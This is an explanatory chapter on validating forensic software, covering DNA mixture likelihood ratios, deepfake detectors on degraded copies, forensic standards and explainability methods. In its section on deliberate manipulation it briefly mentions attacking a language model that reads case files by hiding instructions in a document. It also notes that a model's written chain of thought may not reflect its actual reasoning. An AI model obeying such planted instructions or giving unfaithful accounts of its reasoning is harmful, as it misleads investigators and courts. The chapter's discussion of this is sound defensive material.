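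A bad score can mean that the tool confuses the two kinds of pair, or that it separates them well but overstates its results. To tell these problems apart, a tester can rescale the ratios as favourably as possible without changing their order. In this example, both misleading ratios would become 1, and Cllr would fall by 0.41 to 0.33. The fall reflects poor calibration, and the remainder reflects poor separation.

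Six pairs are far too few for a real study. Even in a large study, Cllr is an average over the cases the tester chose, so ten bad results on hard mixtures can go unnoticed among the results from a hundred easy ones.

### How DNA mixture software weighs contributors

A forensic DNA profile records variants called *alleles* at about twenty places in a person's DNA. A person has two alleles at each place, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument plots the alleles as peaks. Taller peaks generally mean more DNA.

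When a sample contains very little DNA, an allele may not show up, or a stray one may appear. Copying the DNA also produces small false peaks, called *stutter*, next to the real ones. In a mixture, it can be impossible to tell by eye whether a small peak is stutter or belongs to someone who left very little DNA.

One traditional method in the United States gave every possible combination of alleles the same weight and could not handle missing alleles. Probabilistic genotyping instead weights each combination by how well it would explain the peaks.

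Take a swab from a gun with DNA from its owner and one other person. At one place, after allowing for the owner's alleles, suppose the program considers three possible pairs for the other person. The figures are invented:

| Pair of alleles | Weight | Share of population with this pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0320 |
| 14 and 14 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 16 and 16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0020 |

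If the defendant has alleles 14 and 16 and he is the other person, the weight is 0.80. If the other person is a stranger, the program has to average over everyone he might be, which gives the sum of the last column, 0.0355. The likelihood ratio at this place is therefore:

0.80 ÷ 0.0355 ≈ 23

For a defendant with two copies of allele 14, the ratio would be 0.15 ÷ 0.0355, or about 4. The program multiplies the ratios from all the places, so the product can quickly reach millions or billions.

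Multiplication also enlarges small disagreements. If two programs differ by a factor of two at each of twenty places, always in the same direction, their final ratios differ by a factor of about a million.

Real mixtures are much harder. With three unknown people and ten possible pairs for each, there are 1,000 combinations at a single place. STRmix samples these at random, favouring those that fit best, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different answers.

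No laboratory could confirm a ratio of a billion by counting errors. Developers of these programs have pointed out that checking the calibration of such a number directly would take more than a billion comparisons with people who did not contribute to the mixture. A computer can simulate that many people, and some statistical methods need fewer comparisons. But if the laboratory has only 50 mixtures to compare them with, the test still covers only 50 mixtures, however many people it simulates.

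The calculation also leaves out laboratory accidents. If a switched tube or contamination wrongly linked an innocent person to a sample once in 10,000 cases, the true likelihood ratio for a reported match could not be much more than 10,000, however large a number the software produced.

### How far the tests reach

In 2016, PCAST accepted that published tests supported using some programs on mixtures of DNA from three people, provided that the person who contributed least supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the sample contained enough DNA for the method. It wanted more evidence for samples outside that range. STRmix published comments that questioned the scientific basis for this limit, given the studies already in print.

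Testing has since gone well beyond PCAST's limit, so a defence lawyer who cites it as the extent of testing today is out of date. A 2026 review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, describes a validation in which 31 laboratories ran STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and reported consistent performance across different kits, instruments and proportions of DNA. But PCAST's principle still holds, because evidence for a program covers only the range of samples it was tested on.

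PCAST also recommended that NIST evaluate forensic methods continually and report every year, according to the White House (2016). NIST published its review of DNA mixtures as a draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024. In it, Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for working out who contributed to a mixture, and add that a laboratory must support each use with tests on known samples of similar complexity.

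The reviewers set out to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. They gave up on a general verdict, mainly because there is no true ratio to compare a program's answer with. They also found that the public data, which comprised 72 published articles and 20 laboratories' summaries of their own validations, lacked the detail an outsider would need. The summaries typically left out the individual ratios and the details of the samples behind them.

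Several laboratories replied that auditors had already reviewed their studies and invited NIST to inspect the data privately. The reviewers declined because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. An audit under the FBI's standards is also a weak check on accuracy, because the auditor confirms only that the laboratory carried out each required type of study, not that the software performed well.

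Greenspoon and colleagues (2024), as described by Butler and colleagues, ran STRmix and a rival program, TrueAllele, on 48 mock casework mixtures and made 152 comparisons. The two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 in 52% of comparisons, but differed by a factor of at least 10,000 in 26%. Greenspoon and colleagues judged that the difference mattered for the conclusion in only 14 comparisons (9%). In many of the rest, both ratios were too close to 1 to be strong evidence either way.

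The 9% is still troubling. For one four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of more than a million in favour of a person being a contributor, while TrueAllele gave a ratio of more than ten million against. At least one answer was badly misleading. Greenspoon and colleagues traced the difference to how the programs handle missing alleles and stutter.

A researcher at the Netherlands Forensic Institute has argued that a weaker model finds less evidence against true contributors but will not produce strong evidence against many innocent people. If so, most disagreements arise because one program is more cautious than the other. This is consistent with the finding that programs given the same data tend to agree on large ratios. The argument is less reassuring when the person in question left only a trace of DNA, because programs disagree most in those cases.

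### Two programs and one drug package

In a California drug case, the defence asked for DNA tests on two packages, and STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same two-person mixture from one of them. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that both results favoured the proposition that the defendant had not contributed. The likelihood ratio was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the reference population.

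A ratio of 24 leaves plenty of doubt, but a ratio of a million would settle the question for most people. Thompson concludes that such analyses rest on a "lattice of contestable assumptions". He calls for validation on samples that closely resemble the evidence, and criticises how reports and testimony usually present both programs' results.

TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, replied with two co-authors. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in *Commentary on*, attribute the gap to the amount of data each program used. STRmix ignored every peak below a threshold of 40 units of height, which left it 24 peaks. TrueAllele has no such threshold and used 210. They ran STRmix again at other thresholds:

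| Threshold | Peaks used by STRmix | Ratio against the defendant having contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 (used in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

At the lowest of these thresholds, STRmix came close to TrueAllele's lower figure, so the choice of threshold is a good explanation of why the programs disagreed. A program with less data should give a ratio closer to 1, so both programs could be well calibrated and still disagree about this package. Two weather forecasters can likewise both be well calibrated and give different chances of rain tomorrow, if one has satellite images and the other only looks out of the window.

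However, the table also supports Thompson. When Perlin and his co-authors changed a single setting, one program's answer changed by a factor of about nine million. They write that more data yielded more information, but the ratio was higher with 38 peaks than with 54. Some of the faintest peaks may be noise, and validation on very faint samples has to establish whether a program can extract reliable information from them.

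Perlin and his co-authors also give TrueAllele's false negative rate for this item as one in 222 million. That figure comes from the program's own model, not from counting mistakes. A tester would need about 666 million error-free trials to support it directly.

Supporters of STRmix object to trying different thresholds in a live case. The analyst would have several ratios and no good way to choose among them, and might be tempted to pick the one that suits her side. They think a laboratory should set its threshold in advance, based on whether the fainter peaks are reliable. They also argue that when the number of contributors is uncertain, the program should average over the possible numbers instead of reporting a separate ratio for each. Newer versions of STRmix can do this for two consecutive numbers of contributors.

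Trying different thresholds in a case creates a risk that someone will pick the ratio they prefer. But a laboratory can vary its threshold during validation, when no defendant's case depends on the result, and then tell the court how much the ratios changed. A jury that hears a ratio of 24 should also know whether a slightly different threshold would have produced a million.

In this case the disagreement did little harm, because both ratios favoured the defendant. Perlin and his co-authors report that the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge and offered a plea agreement.

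### What the standards require

Several standards require laboratories to validate their methods, but none guarantees a particular error rate. ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate methods that it develops itself or uses outside their intended scope, and to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements.

ISO 21043 is a newer standard written for forensic science. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues list its five parts, which run from vocabulary to reporting, in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*. According to NIST, Part 3 includes requirements for validation. ISO states that Part 3 applies to all forensic disciplines but leaves the recovery of digital data to another standard. Part 4, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers the interpretation of findings. It applies whether an opinion rests directly on human judgement or on a statistical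 model, so it still applies when an expert uses software to produce the ratio.

England and Wales have gone further and put their requirements into law. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) is version 2 of a statutory code of practice and has been in force since 2 October 2025. Laboratories that must comply with its technical requirements have to:

- compare their test data in detail with what the users of the result need
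- have someone who neither developed the method nor ran the validation evaluate the results
- write a report that would let an outsider judge whether the work was adequate, and make the raw data available for inspection if required
- prepare a short statement in plain language of the method's strengths, weaknesses and limitations
- keep the validation records for 30 years after they last use the method

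For methods that depend on interpretation, such as comparing marks or handwriting, the Code also recommends tests on representative material for which the correct answer is known. Good material of this kind is still scarce. The Forensic Science Regulator (2025) reported in December that police fingerprint departments would get extra ground truth data through a national support body. By then, 60 of the 63 organisations accredited under the first version of the Code had moved to the second, after the accreditation body reviewed their documents.

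The Code does not yet apply to some activities, including speech and audio analysis, so an expert who checks whether a threatening voice message uses a cloned voice may have no duty under it to validate the software.

The Code's rules on changes affect systems that learn, although none of the requirements described here is specific to them. Even when a laboratory replaces equipment with the same make and model, it may have to check for differences in the software. If it finds that a change could influence results, it must validate the method again. Retraining a face matcher or a voice-clone detector on new data could influence almost any result, so a tool that kept learning from each case would need constant revalidation. The practical solution is to freeze one version, test it, and treat each update as a new method until tests show otherwise.

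If the vendor trained the tool on the same photographs or recordings that a laboratory later uses to test it, the test may understate how often the tool is wrong on new material. The laboratory can avoid this by making its own test material and keeping it from the vendor.

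## Testing the tool on degraded, changed and manipulated material

A tool can fail after it passes validation, even if the laboratory freezes the version it tested. The material in real cases may be more degraded than the test material, new kinds of material may appear, or someone may tamper with the input. The laboratory may also install an update that changes the tool. A single error rate does not show any of these problems, so each needs its own test.

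### Poor copies

Suppose a laboratory wants a tool that detects cloned voices, for cases like the threatening voice message. It has several hundred recordings, half genuine and half fake. Police seldom receive an original file, so staff also make worse copies of every recording and run the tool on those. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Copy | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
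|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 96% | 2% | 48 |
| Sent through a messaging app | 89% | 3% | 30 |
| Forwarded several times | 76% | 5% | 15 |
| Played aloud and recorded again | 55% | 20% | 3 |

A graph of these rates against quality is a *performance curve*. Pooling the four rows would give a ratio of about 11, which is far too low for an original file and nearly four times too high for a recording of a recording. An expert should therefore use the row that matches the exhibit.

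The laboratory has to degrade the genuine recordings as well as the fakes, because a bad copy of a genuine recording can also look suspicious. It also has to know where its casework falls on the curve. The British face recognition test, for example, covered only the good end, while most burglary footage falls at the poor end.

### New fakes and new versions

Even when a tool's software is frozen, people can make fakes with newly released generators. *EA-Swin* (2026), which introduces a new detector, reports that highly realistic videos from generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 have exposed the limits of existing methods. The problem is real, although people who present a new detector have some reason to stress the weaknesses of older ones.

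A laboratory can keep a fixed reference set to check whether an update has altered the tool's answers, and a supply of fresh material to check whether the tool still works on what people are making now.

An update that fixes one weakness in a tool can create another. In *SynthForensics* (2026), detectors trained on videos generated entirely from text performed well on newer videos of that kind but poorly on older fakes that alter real footage.

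An overall score can hide a drop in accuracy on one type of manipulation. Suppose the old version of a tool catches 90 of 100 face swaps and 50 of 100 fully generated videos, and the new version catches 60 and 95. The total rises from 140 to 155, so the vendor can truthfully advertise an improvement. But the new version misses four times as many face swaps, and a laboratory that mostly handles face swaps would be better off with the old one.

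### Deliberate manipulation

A detector that still works after untargeted damage, such as heavy compression by a messaging app, may fail on a small alteration by a forger, who can choose the changes that reduce its accuracy most.

A laboratory can test how well a tool resists manipulation by asking people who did not build it to defeat it. These testers alter fake recordings that the tool catches, then count how many get past it and still convince a listener. They should also try to make genuine recordings look fake, since a guilty person may want to discredit real evidence. The report should state how much the testers knew about the tool and how many attempts they had, because a forger with unlimited access can keep trying until something works. Someone can similarly attack a language model that reads case files by hiding instructions in a document.

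### What detectors of AI-generated media look for

Some detectors look for statistical traces of generation in an image. An image contains coarse patterns, such as a wall that gradually darkens towards one corner, and fine patterns, in which brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Generators calculate an image instead of recording light through a lens, and this often leaves unusual fine patterns.

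In July 2026, Nvidia unveiled a detector that looks for such patterns. Nvidia designed it mainly for videos from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. According to PetaPixel's *Nvidia’s AI Video Detector Sounds Like the Tool the World Desperately Needs* (2026), the detector crops frames to 504 by 504 pixels, scores each from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), and averages the scores.

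Compression makes files smaller partly by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Either can remove the trace the tool relies on while leaving the picture convincing. A new generator may not leave that trace.

Other tools examine a file's structure, which differs slightly depending on the phone or editing program that created it. *Proving what's real in a synthetic world*, published by Magnet Forensics, which sells such a tool, recommends this method over judging how an image looks. The method works best on original files, because a messaging app that compresses a video writes a new file, whose structure may reveal more about the app than about the camera.

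Nvidia reports that its detector is right up to 92% of the time on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50%. The share of wrong answers thus more than doubles, from 8% to 18%, though GamesBeat's *Nvidia AI helps newsrooms detect fake videos* describes the tool as still effective after compression. If the detector errs equally often on real and fake videos, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 11.5 to about 4.6.

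A ratio of 4.6 is weak evidence when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 videos in police files were fake, the detector would flag about 8 of them, along with 178 genuine ones. Nvidia markets the tool to newsrooms as one signal among several, which suits this level of accuracy, but its catalogue also mentions offline use for forensic analysis.

Averaging scores across frames can hide manipulation when only part of a video is fake. Suppose 20 of 600 frames show an altered face and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.08, so the video looks genuine, even though those 20 frames may be the ones that matter in court.

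### The fall from earlier benchmarks

Academic deepfake detectors once looked almost perfect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that people had encountered online. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Users of social media or of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged nearly all of this material in 2024 as possibly fake. It came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

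Seven labellers searched for each item's original source and looked for signs of manipulation, such as lip movements that did not match the speech. They excluded items they could not label. The researchers then ran three freely available detectors on each type of media and compared the results with those on earlier test sets.

Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The first two columns are averages over the three detectors:

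| | Free detectors, earlier test sets | Free detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial detector, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report an average fall in performance of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their detailed video figures give a smaller fall of about 41%, but even then the free detectors did little better than chance.

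Old training material explains much of the failure. When the researchers retrained the free detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%. The best commercial products reached 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Contracts barred the researchers from saying which results belonged to which company, so a police force can't use them to choose a product.

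The best commercial image detector almost never flagged a genuine image, so a flag from it was strong evidence that an image was fake. But it missed 29% of the fakes. A clean result was therefore only about three times as probable for a genuine image as for a fake, which is far too little evidence for an expert to call an image authentic.

The detectors also made more errors on the kinds of material police are likely to encounter. Video detectors were 31% less accurate when a video mixed real and altered faces. Even after retraining, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, so a radio playing behind a threatening message could make the result less reliable.

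Some features of the study make the detectors look better than they were. The researchers left out files on which a detector failed to run. For audio that they could not trace to a source, they labelled a clip fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial detectors. But people often submitted items they found hard to judge, so the collection is probably harder than ordinary media, as disputed evidence probably is too.

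### Results from 2025 and 2026

The detectors in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and some later work is more encouraging. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) describes a detector trained on videos from a single generator. Its developers replaced some of the frequency bands in the training videos so that the detector would rely more on traces that many generators share. They report a significant gain in accuracy over earlier methods on videos from a wide range of other generators, including very recent ones. If independent tests confirm this, a detector would not need training on every new generator's videos to detect them.

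In *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found that people did significantly better than leading detectors, particularly on low- and medium-quality videos. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes research with a similar result for video, though software was far better than people at spotting fake images. An agency therefore should not assume that a detector that outperforms its staff on images will also do so on video.

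Vendors often report much higher figures. *This leading AI-detection company just gave you the tool* (Williamson, 2026) reports that Pangram, a detection company, claims 99.96% accuracy for its new image model. That figure means little unless the buyer knows which files the company used and how badly compression had damaged them.

Blind tests are more informative. *Advancing reliable synthetic video detection* (2026) describes a competition in which 12 teams made over 600 submissions in 90 days under fully blind conditions. A police force could run a smaller competition for vendors who want its business, using video copies as poor in quality as those in its own cases.

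### A tool for Canadian courts

Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a two-year project to build a free, open-source detector for courts. The detector combines several leading algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. In October 2026, Grossman said she had tried it in two real situations, and that both times the algorithms did not agree enough to be helpful (Global News, *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’*).

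Voting helps when the voters make different mistakes. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three depend on fine detail that a messaging app has removed, they may fail together, and then the vote adds little. Grossman cites compression as part of the difficulty, along with lost metadata (information stored with a file, such as when it was made and on what device).

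Two attempts are too few to measure how well the tool works. Its lack of a confident verdict when its algorithms disagreed is a strength, because an inconclusive result is more useful to a court than a wrong one. Grossman says her team has become less confident that a single tool could be the answer.

### Magnet's comparison with human examiners

On 26 October, Magnet Forensics (2026) announced a new research programme and its first peer-reviewed study, in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. The study tests an AI system, part of the company's product Magnet Verify, that interprets the technical results of an authentication examination. Magnet promotes this kind of automated analysis as helping investigators and prosecutors who lack the expertise to read such results themselves.

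The researchers prepared 14 video files whose history they knew. According to the company's announcement, published by Forensic Focus as *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (2026), the files included camera originals, edited files, social media content, AI-generated media and files designed to be hard to classify. Twenty trained examiners assessed each file, and the researchers compared the examiners' opinions and the system's conclusions with the files' known histories.

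Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system* claims that the system "performs 22% better than a human", but it tested the system on only 14 files. If the figure means 22 percentage points, the gap is about three files. Twenty examiners are a reasonable sample, but their 280 opinions cover the same 14 files. Even a perfect score on 14 independent files would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 19%.

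Magnet sells the product and says it published the research partly to build confidence in the product. The programme for the 2026 conference of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) lists Brandon Epstein, who works for Magnet, as one of the study's two presenters. Magnet's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, and publishing a study that others can criticise is better than publishing an accuracy figure alone. But someone without a stake in the product should repeat the test on several hundred files that Magnet did not choose.

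### Will detection keep losing ground?

Pessimists point out that a forger can test a fake against the detectors on the market before sending it, whereas a detector's developers may see a new generator only after its release. As generated video comes closer to camera footage, it also contains fewer detectable signs of forgery. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have both warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for US courts, where judges are considering changes to the evidence rules, including a draft Rule 901(c) on alleged fabrications. The problem seems rare in court so far, since only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake.

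How well detectors work depends largely on whether different generators leave shared traces that survive ordinary compression. *Seeing What Matters* gives some reason to believe shared traces exist, but the evidence that they survive compression is weaker, given Nvidia's figures and the success of human viewers on poor video. Detectors may therefore keep up with new generators reasonably well on clean files but remain unreliable on the poor copies that police usually receive.

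The main alternative is to record where a file came from. Microsoft published a report on such methods in February 2026. A camera can attach a digitally signed record to a video when it makes the file. Anyone can later check whether the file still matches that record, and improvements in generators do not weaken this check.

Many genuine files have no provenance record. Grossman notes that the original may be gone by the time a dispute reaches court years later. Even a valid signature shows only that a particular camera made the file, and someone could have pointed that camera at a screen.

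In most current cases, the best approach is to combine methods. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* (2024), guidance from a US working group on digital evidence, tells examiners to check whether a video's content, context and structure fit what people say about it. For the threatening voice message, an examiner could compare the copies on both phones, ask the app's operator for delivery records, and find out where the alleged speaker was at the time. Even Attestiv, which sells detection software, says detection "is not sufficient on its own", according to Help Net Security's *Attestiv DeepScan combines AI and forensic analysis for file validation* (2026).

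Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Postiglione and colleagues found that people and detectors tended to make different mistakes, and that combining their judgements eliminated high-confidence errors. Delivery records should be even more independent, because compression does not affect them.

### When a tool should return no answer

Many detectors will produce a score for almost any file, so the laboratory has to decide in advance when to disregard it. It should report no result when:

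- the exhibit falls outside the range it has tested, for example because the recording is mostly silent or in an untested language
- the score is about as common among genuine files as among fakes
- the tool's component methods disagree, and the tests do not show how much weight that combination deserves
- someone appears to have altered the file to mislead the tool

When the tool gives no result, the written report should give the reason, because a reader may otherwise take "no result" to mean "no sign of editing".

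A buyer should ask how often the tool gave no answer in tests and on which kinds of file, just as they should ask about inconclusive results in a validation study.

### When an update needs new validation

Different changes call for different amounts of retesting:

| Change | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|
| New model, training data or threshold | Validate again, and compare the versions separately on each kind of file |
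| New way of preparing files, such as different resizing | Validate again, because this step can remove the traces the tool needs |
| New menu or report layout | Rerun the reference set, and carry on if every score is identical |
| Same tool, but an important new generator or messaging app | Test on fresh material before using the tool on files that may come from it |
| Online service that the vendor can change without notice | Run fixed check files before each case, and stop if a score changes unexpectedly |

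The laboratory should run both versions on the same files, since a small retest on different files can easily fail to detect a decline. If the miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of misses among 50 fakes rises only from 2.5 to 5, a difference that could be due to chance. With the same files, staff can examine every file on which the two versions disagree.

Some of those disagreements will reveal mistakes by the old version. The laboratory should then look for past cases with similar files and tell the prosecution and the defence if a reported result may have been wrong.

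## Explaining how the tool reached its result

When two versions of a tool give different results for the same file, the laboratory will want to know why. Other people also want explanations, but for different purposes. Suppose software examines the DNA profile from the phone case in the warehouse burglary and estimates that four people contributed to it.

The analyst wants to catch a mistake before it does harm, so she needs to see which features of this profile led to the answer and whether any of them is an artefact. The defence lawyer, who wants to contest the result, needs the exact inputs and steps so that his own expert can change one and see what happens. The judge has to decide whether the method is reliable, and the software's record on similar mixtures is more useful for that than the details of this estimate. The developer wants to fix the software and will look for patterns across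 hundreds of wrong estimates.

An agency can require a model simple enough for people to read, add explanations to a more complex model, or rely on validation without explanations.

### A score that anyone can check

An interpretable model can be as simple as a list of points. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, reproduce a formula from New Mexico that scores the risk that an arrested person will commit a new crime. The last two columns apply it to an invented man of 24:

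| Factor | Points available | His file | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Another charge pending at the time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1, or 2 for three or more | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1, or 2 for two or more | 1 | 1 |
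| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 5 |

His lawyer checks the list against the court file and finds that prosecutors had dropped the pending charge a month before the arrest, but nobody had updated the database. Correcting the error lowers the score from 8 to 5.

If the software had reported only "8 out of 13", the lawyer could still have obtained the man's record. But he would not have known that a pending charge counted at all, let alone that it was worth more than any other item. Errors like this are common in criminal records. Garrett and Rudin cite a US Supreme Court case in which police arrested a man because the police database still listed a warrant that had been recalled months earlier.

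The list also shows that the score leaves out the crime for which police have just arrested the man, which may surprise a judge who assumes it is included. However, the list doesn't show whether people with 8 points reoffend more often than people with 5, because that requires data on whether those people later reoffended.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, think criminal justice should use interpretable models unless the government can justify something else. They argue that the data are full of errors, and that lawyers and judges can find those errors only if they can see how a tool uses the data. They also call it a myth that opaque models are more accurate, a belief that leads many people to accept such models. Rudin was still arguing against black boxes in an August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics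 of simplicity* (2026).

Their evidence is strongest for *tabular data*, in which each case is a row of facts such as age and number of convictions. In the studies they cite, very small interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as complex ones. One theory is that chance strongly affects whether someone commits another crime, so many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

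Software can estimate the number of contributors to a DNA mixture from summary figures, such as the number of alleles and the heights of the peaks. *Estimating the number of contributors to a DNA profile using decision trees* describes a decision tree that does this through a series of simple questions, which an analyst can follow from start to finish. Veldhuis, Ariëns and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in forensics*, report that this tree was over 10% less accurate than a random forest, a model that combines many trees and is much harder to follow. The difference in accuracy matters because a wrong number of contributors can change the likelihood ratio enormously.

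Interpretable methods can do better than a single decision tree. Newer ones search much more thoroughly for a small set of useful variables and might close the accuracy gap, but a laboratory should test both kinds of model on the same profiles before assuming they are equally accurate. The tree's performance also depended crucially on the filters that remove stutter and other artefacts, so an analyst could follow every question in the tree and still get a wrong answer because the filters missed a false peak.

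Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks currently work best for images and sound. These models pass raw data through many layers of calculation, which are normally impossible to follow. Garrett and Rudin argue that designers can build a network that lets people see how it reached its result, and cite a 2019 study of one that identified birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It could show, for example, that it had relied on a woodpecker's red cap, and it was as accurate as the opaque networks in the study.

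Birds are a favourable example because birdwatchers already have names for the marks that distinguish species, whereas two brothers may differ only in proportions that nobody has a word for. Researchers are trying similar ideas on faces. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) compares faces using small patches of each photograph, and its method did significantly better than one that compares faces region by region. Part of the gain comes from matching patches across different regions of the face, which helps when one head is turned but probably makes the comparison harder for a person to follow.

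The claim that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones is unproven for speech. The part of Garrett and Rudin's article that argues for equal accuracy covers birds, reoffending, diabetes and marketing, but not voices. Some other critics of opaque models are less optimistic. Babic and Cohen (2023) call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", but think that interpretable models involve real trade-offs in performance. An agency that buys a risk score should therefore expect an interpretable one, but it has much less reason to expect an interpretable face matcher or voice comparison system that is equally accurate.

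### How SHAP, LIME and heat maps work

A post hoc explanation leaves the complex model in place and uses a second method to describe its result.

**SHAP** divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model estimates the number of contributors from two facts: the largest number of alleles at any one place, and the total number of alleles. Its average estimate over all profiles is 3.0. For this profile it would estimate 3.6 if it had only the largest count, 2.8 if it had only the total, and 3.2 with both. The effect of each fact depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

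| Order | Effect of largest count | Effect of total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest count first | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total first | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The values add up to the prediction:

3.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2

The model that Veldhuis and colleagues explained has 19 inputs, which can be present or absent in about half a million combinations, so programs use shortcuts to avoid testing every one. Humphries (2024) describes a fast way to calculate SHAP values even for a neural network that classifies DNA profiles.

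A harder problem is how to define an "absent" input. Programs often substitute values from other cases, which can create an impossible profile. For example, with the DNA kit that Veldhuis and colleagues used, a profile cannot have 150 alleles in total if no locus has more than two.

**LIME** makes many slightly altered copies of an input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. If review software ranks a message highly, LIME might delete random words from copies of it, and the score might fall most when "warehouse" is missing. The formula describes how the model behaves on messages similar to this one and may be quite wrong for others.

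**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that affect the tool's score most. One way to make a map is to cover each small patch in turn and record how far the score falls. Another is to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

**Counterfactual** explanations show a small change to the input that would have changed the result. In one example from Veldhuis and colleagues, the model estimated that a DNA mixture from three people had four contributors. It would have estimated three if the total number of alleles had been 96 instead of 98. A DNA expert who saw this pointed out that two of the 98 peaks could easily be artefacts, and concluded that the estimate was wrong.

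A language model can write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, but that text may not match how the model reached the answer.

### Testing an explanation

Garrett and Rudin think post hoc explanations are too unreliable for criminal cases. They say different explanation methods regularly disagree about the same result, and explanations tend to be wrong on close decisions, where people need them most. For images, a heat map may only highlight edges and look much the same whether the model was right or wrong.

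A laboratory can test the stability of an explanation itself by generating it several times for the same input. LIME chooses its altered copies of the input at random, so its explanations may vary from run to run. Staff can also make a change that should not matter, such as saving a photograph at slightly lower quality. If the tool's score hardly changes but different parts of the input rank as most important, an expert should not quote the explanation in a report.

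An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model did. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* uses two tests of faithfulness. The deletion test removes the highlighted regions step by step and measures how far the similarity score falls, while the insertion test reveals them step by step and measures how far it rises. Suppose two photographs have a similarity score of 0.80. If covering the most highlighted tenth of one face lowers the score to 0.35, and covering a random tenth lowers it only to 0.75, the highlighted regions matter to the score. If both lower it to 0.75, the highlighting is no better than a random choice.

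A weakness of the deletion test is that the score may fall only because a face with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes a better check. The researchers pasted parts of another person's face, such as the eyes, into a photograph, so they knew which regions a good map should highlight. They report that their maps responded to the changes.

Even a faithful map may not help a detective. In the tests on face patches, the nose and eyes were usually the most important regions, and covering them had a similar effect whether the two photographs showed the same person or different people. A map that highlights the eyes therefore does little to distinguish the burglar from a man with similar eyes.

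Explanations that summarise many cases can mislead too. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. If a higher value raises the prediction in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the plot is a flat line and the input seems to have no effect. *Explaining Artificial Intelligence with Care* (2022) warns that these plots can mislead in forensic work and proposes a measure of how far people can rely on a given plot.

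### The case for validation without explanation

Some forensic statisticians think the demand for explanations is a mistake. *The opacity myth* (Morrison, Basu and colleagues, 2022) responds to an interview study that asked lawyers, judges and others about algorithms that even their developers supposedly cannot understand. Morrison and colleagues develop such systems and say they understand them perfectly well. They can describe the algorithms exactly and share the data and software. In their view, the real opacity lies in the judgement of a human examiner who relies on training and experience.

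They accept that jurors are unlikely to understand the statistics, but they don't think jurors need to. A juror needs to know whether someone has tested the system under conditions that represent the case well enough, and whether it did well enough in that test.

This is a strong argument because a method can be easy to explain and still be bad. A voice expert might say that the threatening message and the suspect's phone calls share an unusual vowel. Anyone can follow this explanation, but it means little without data on how many other speakers have the same vowel.

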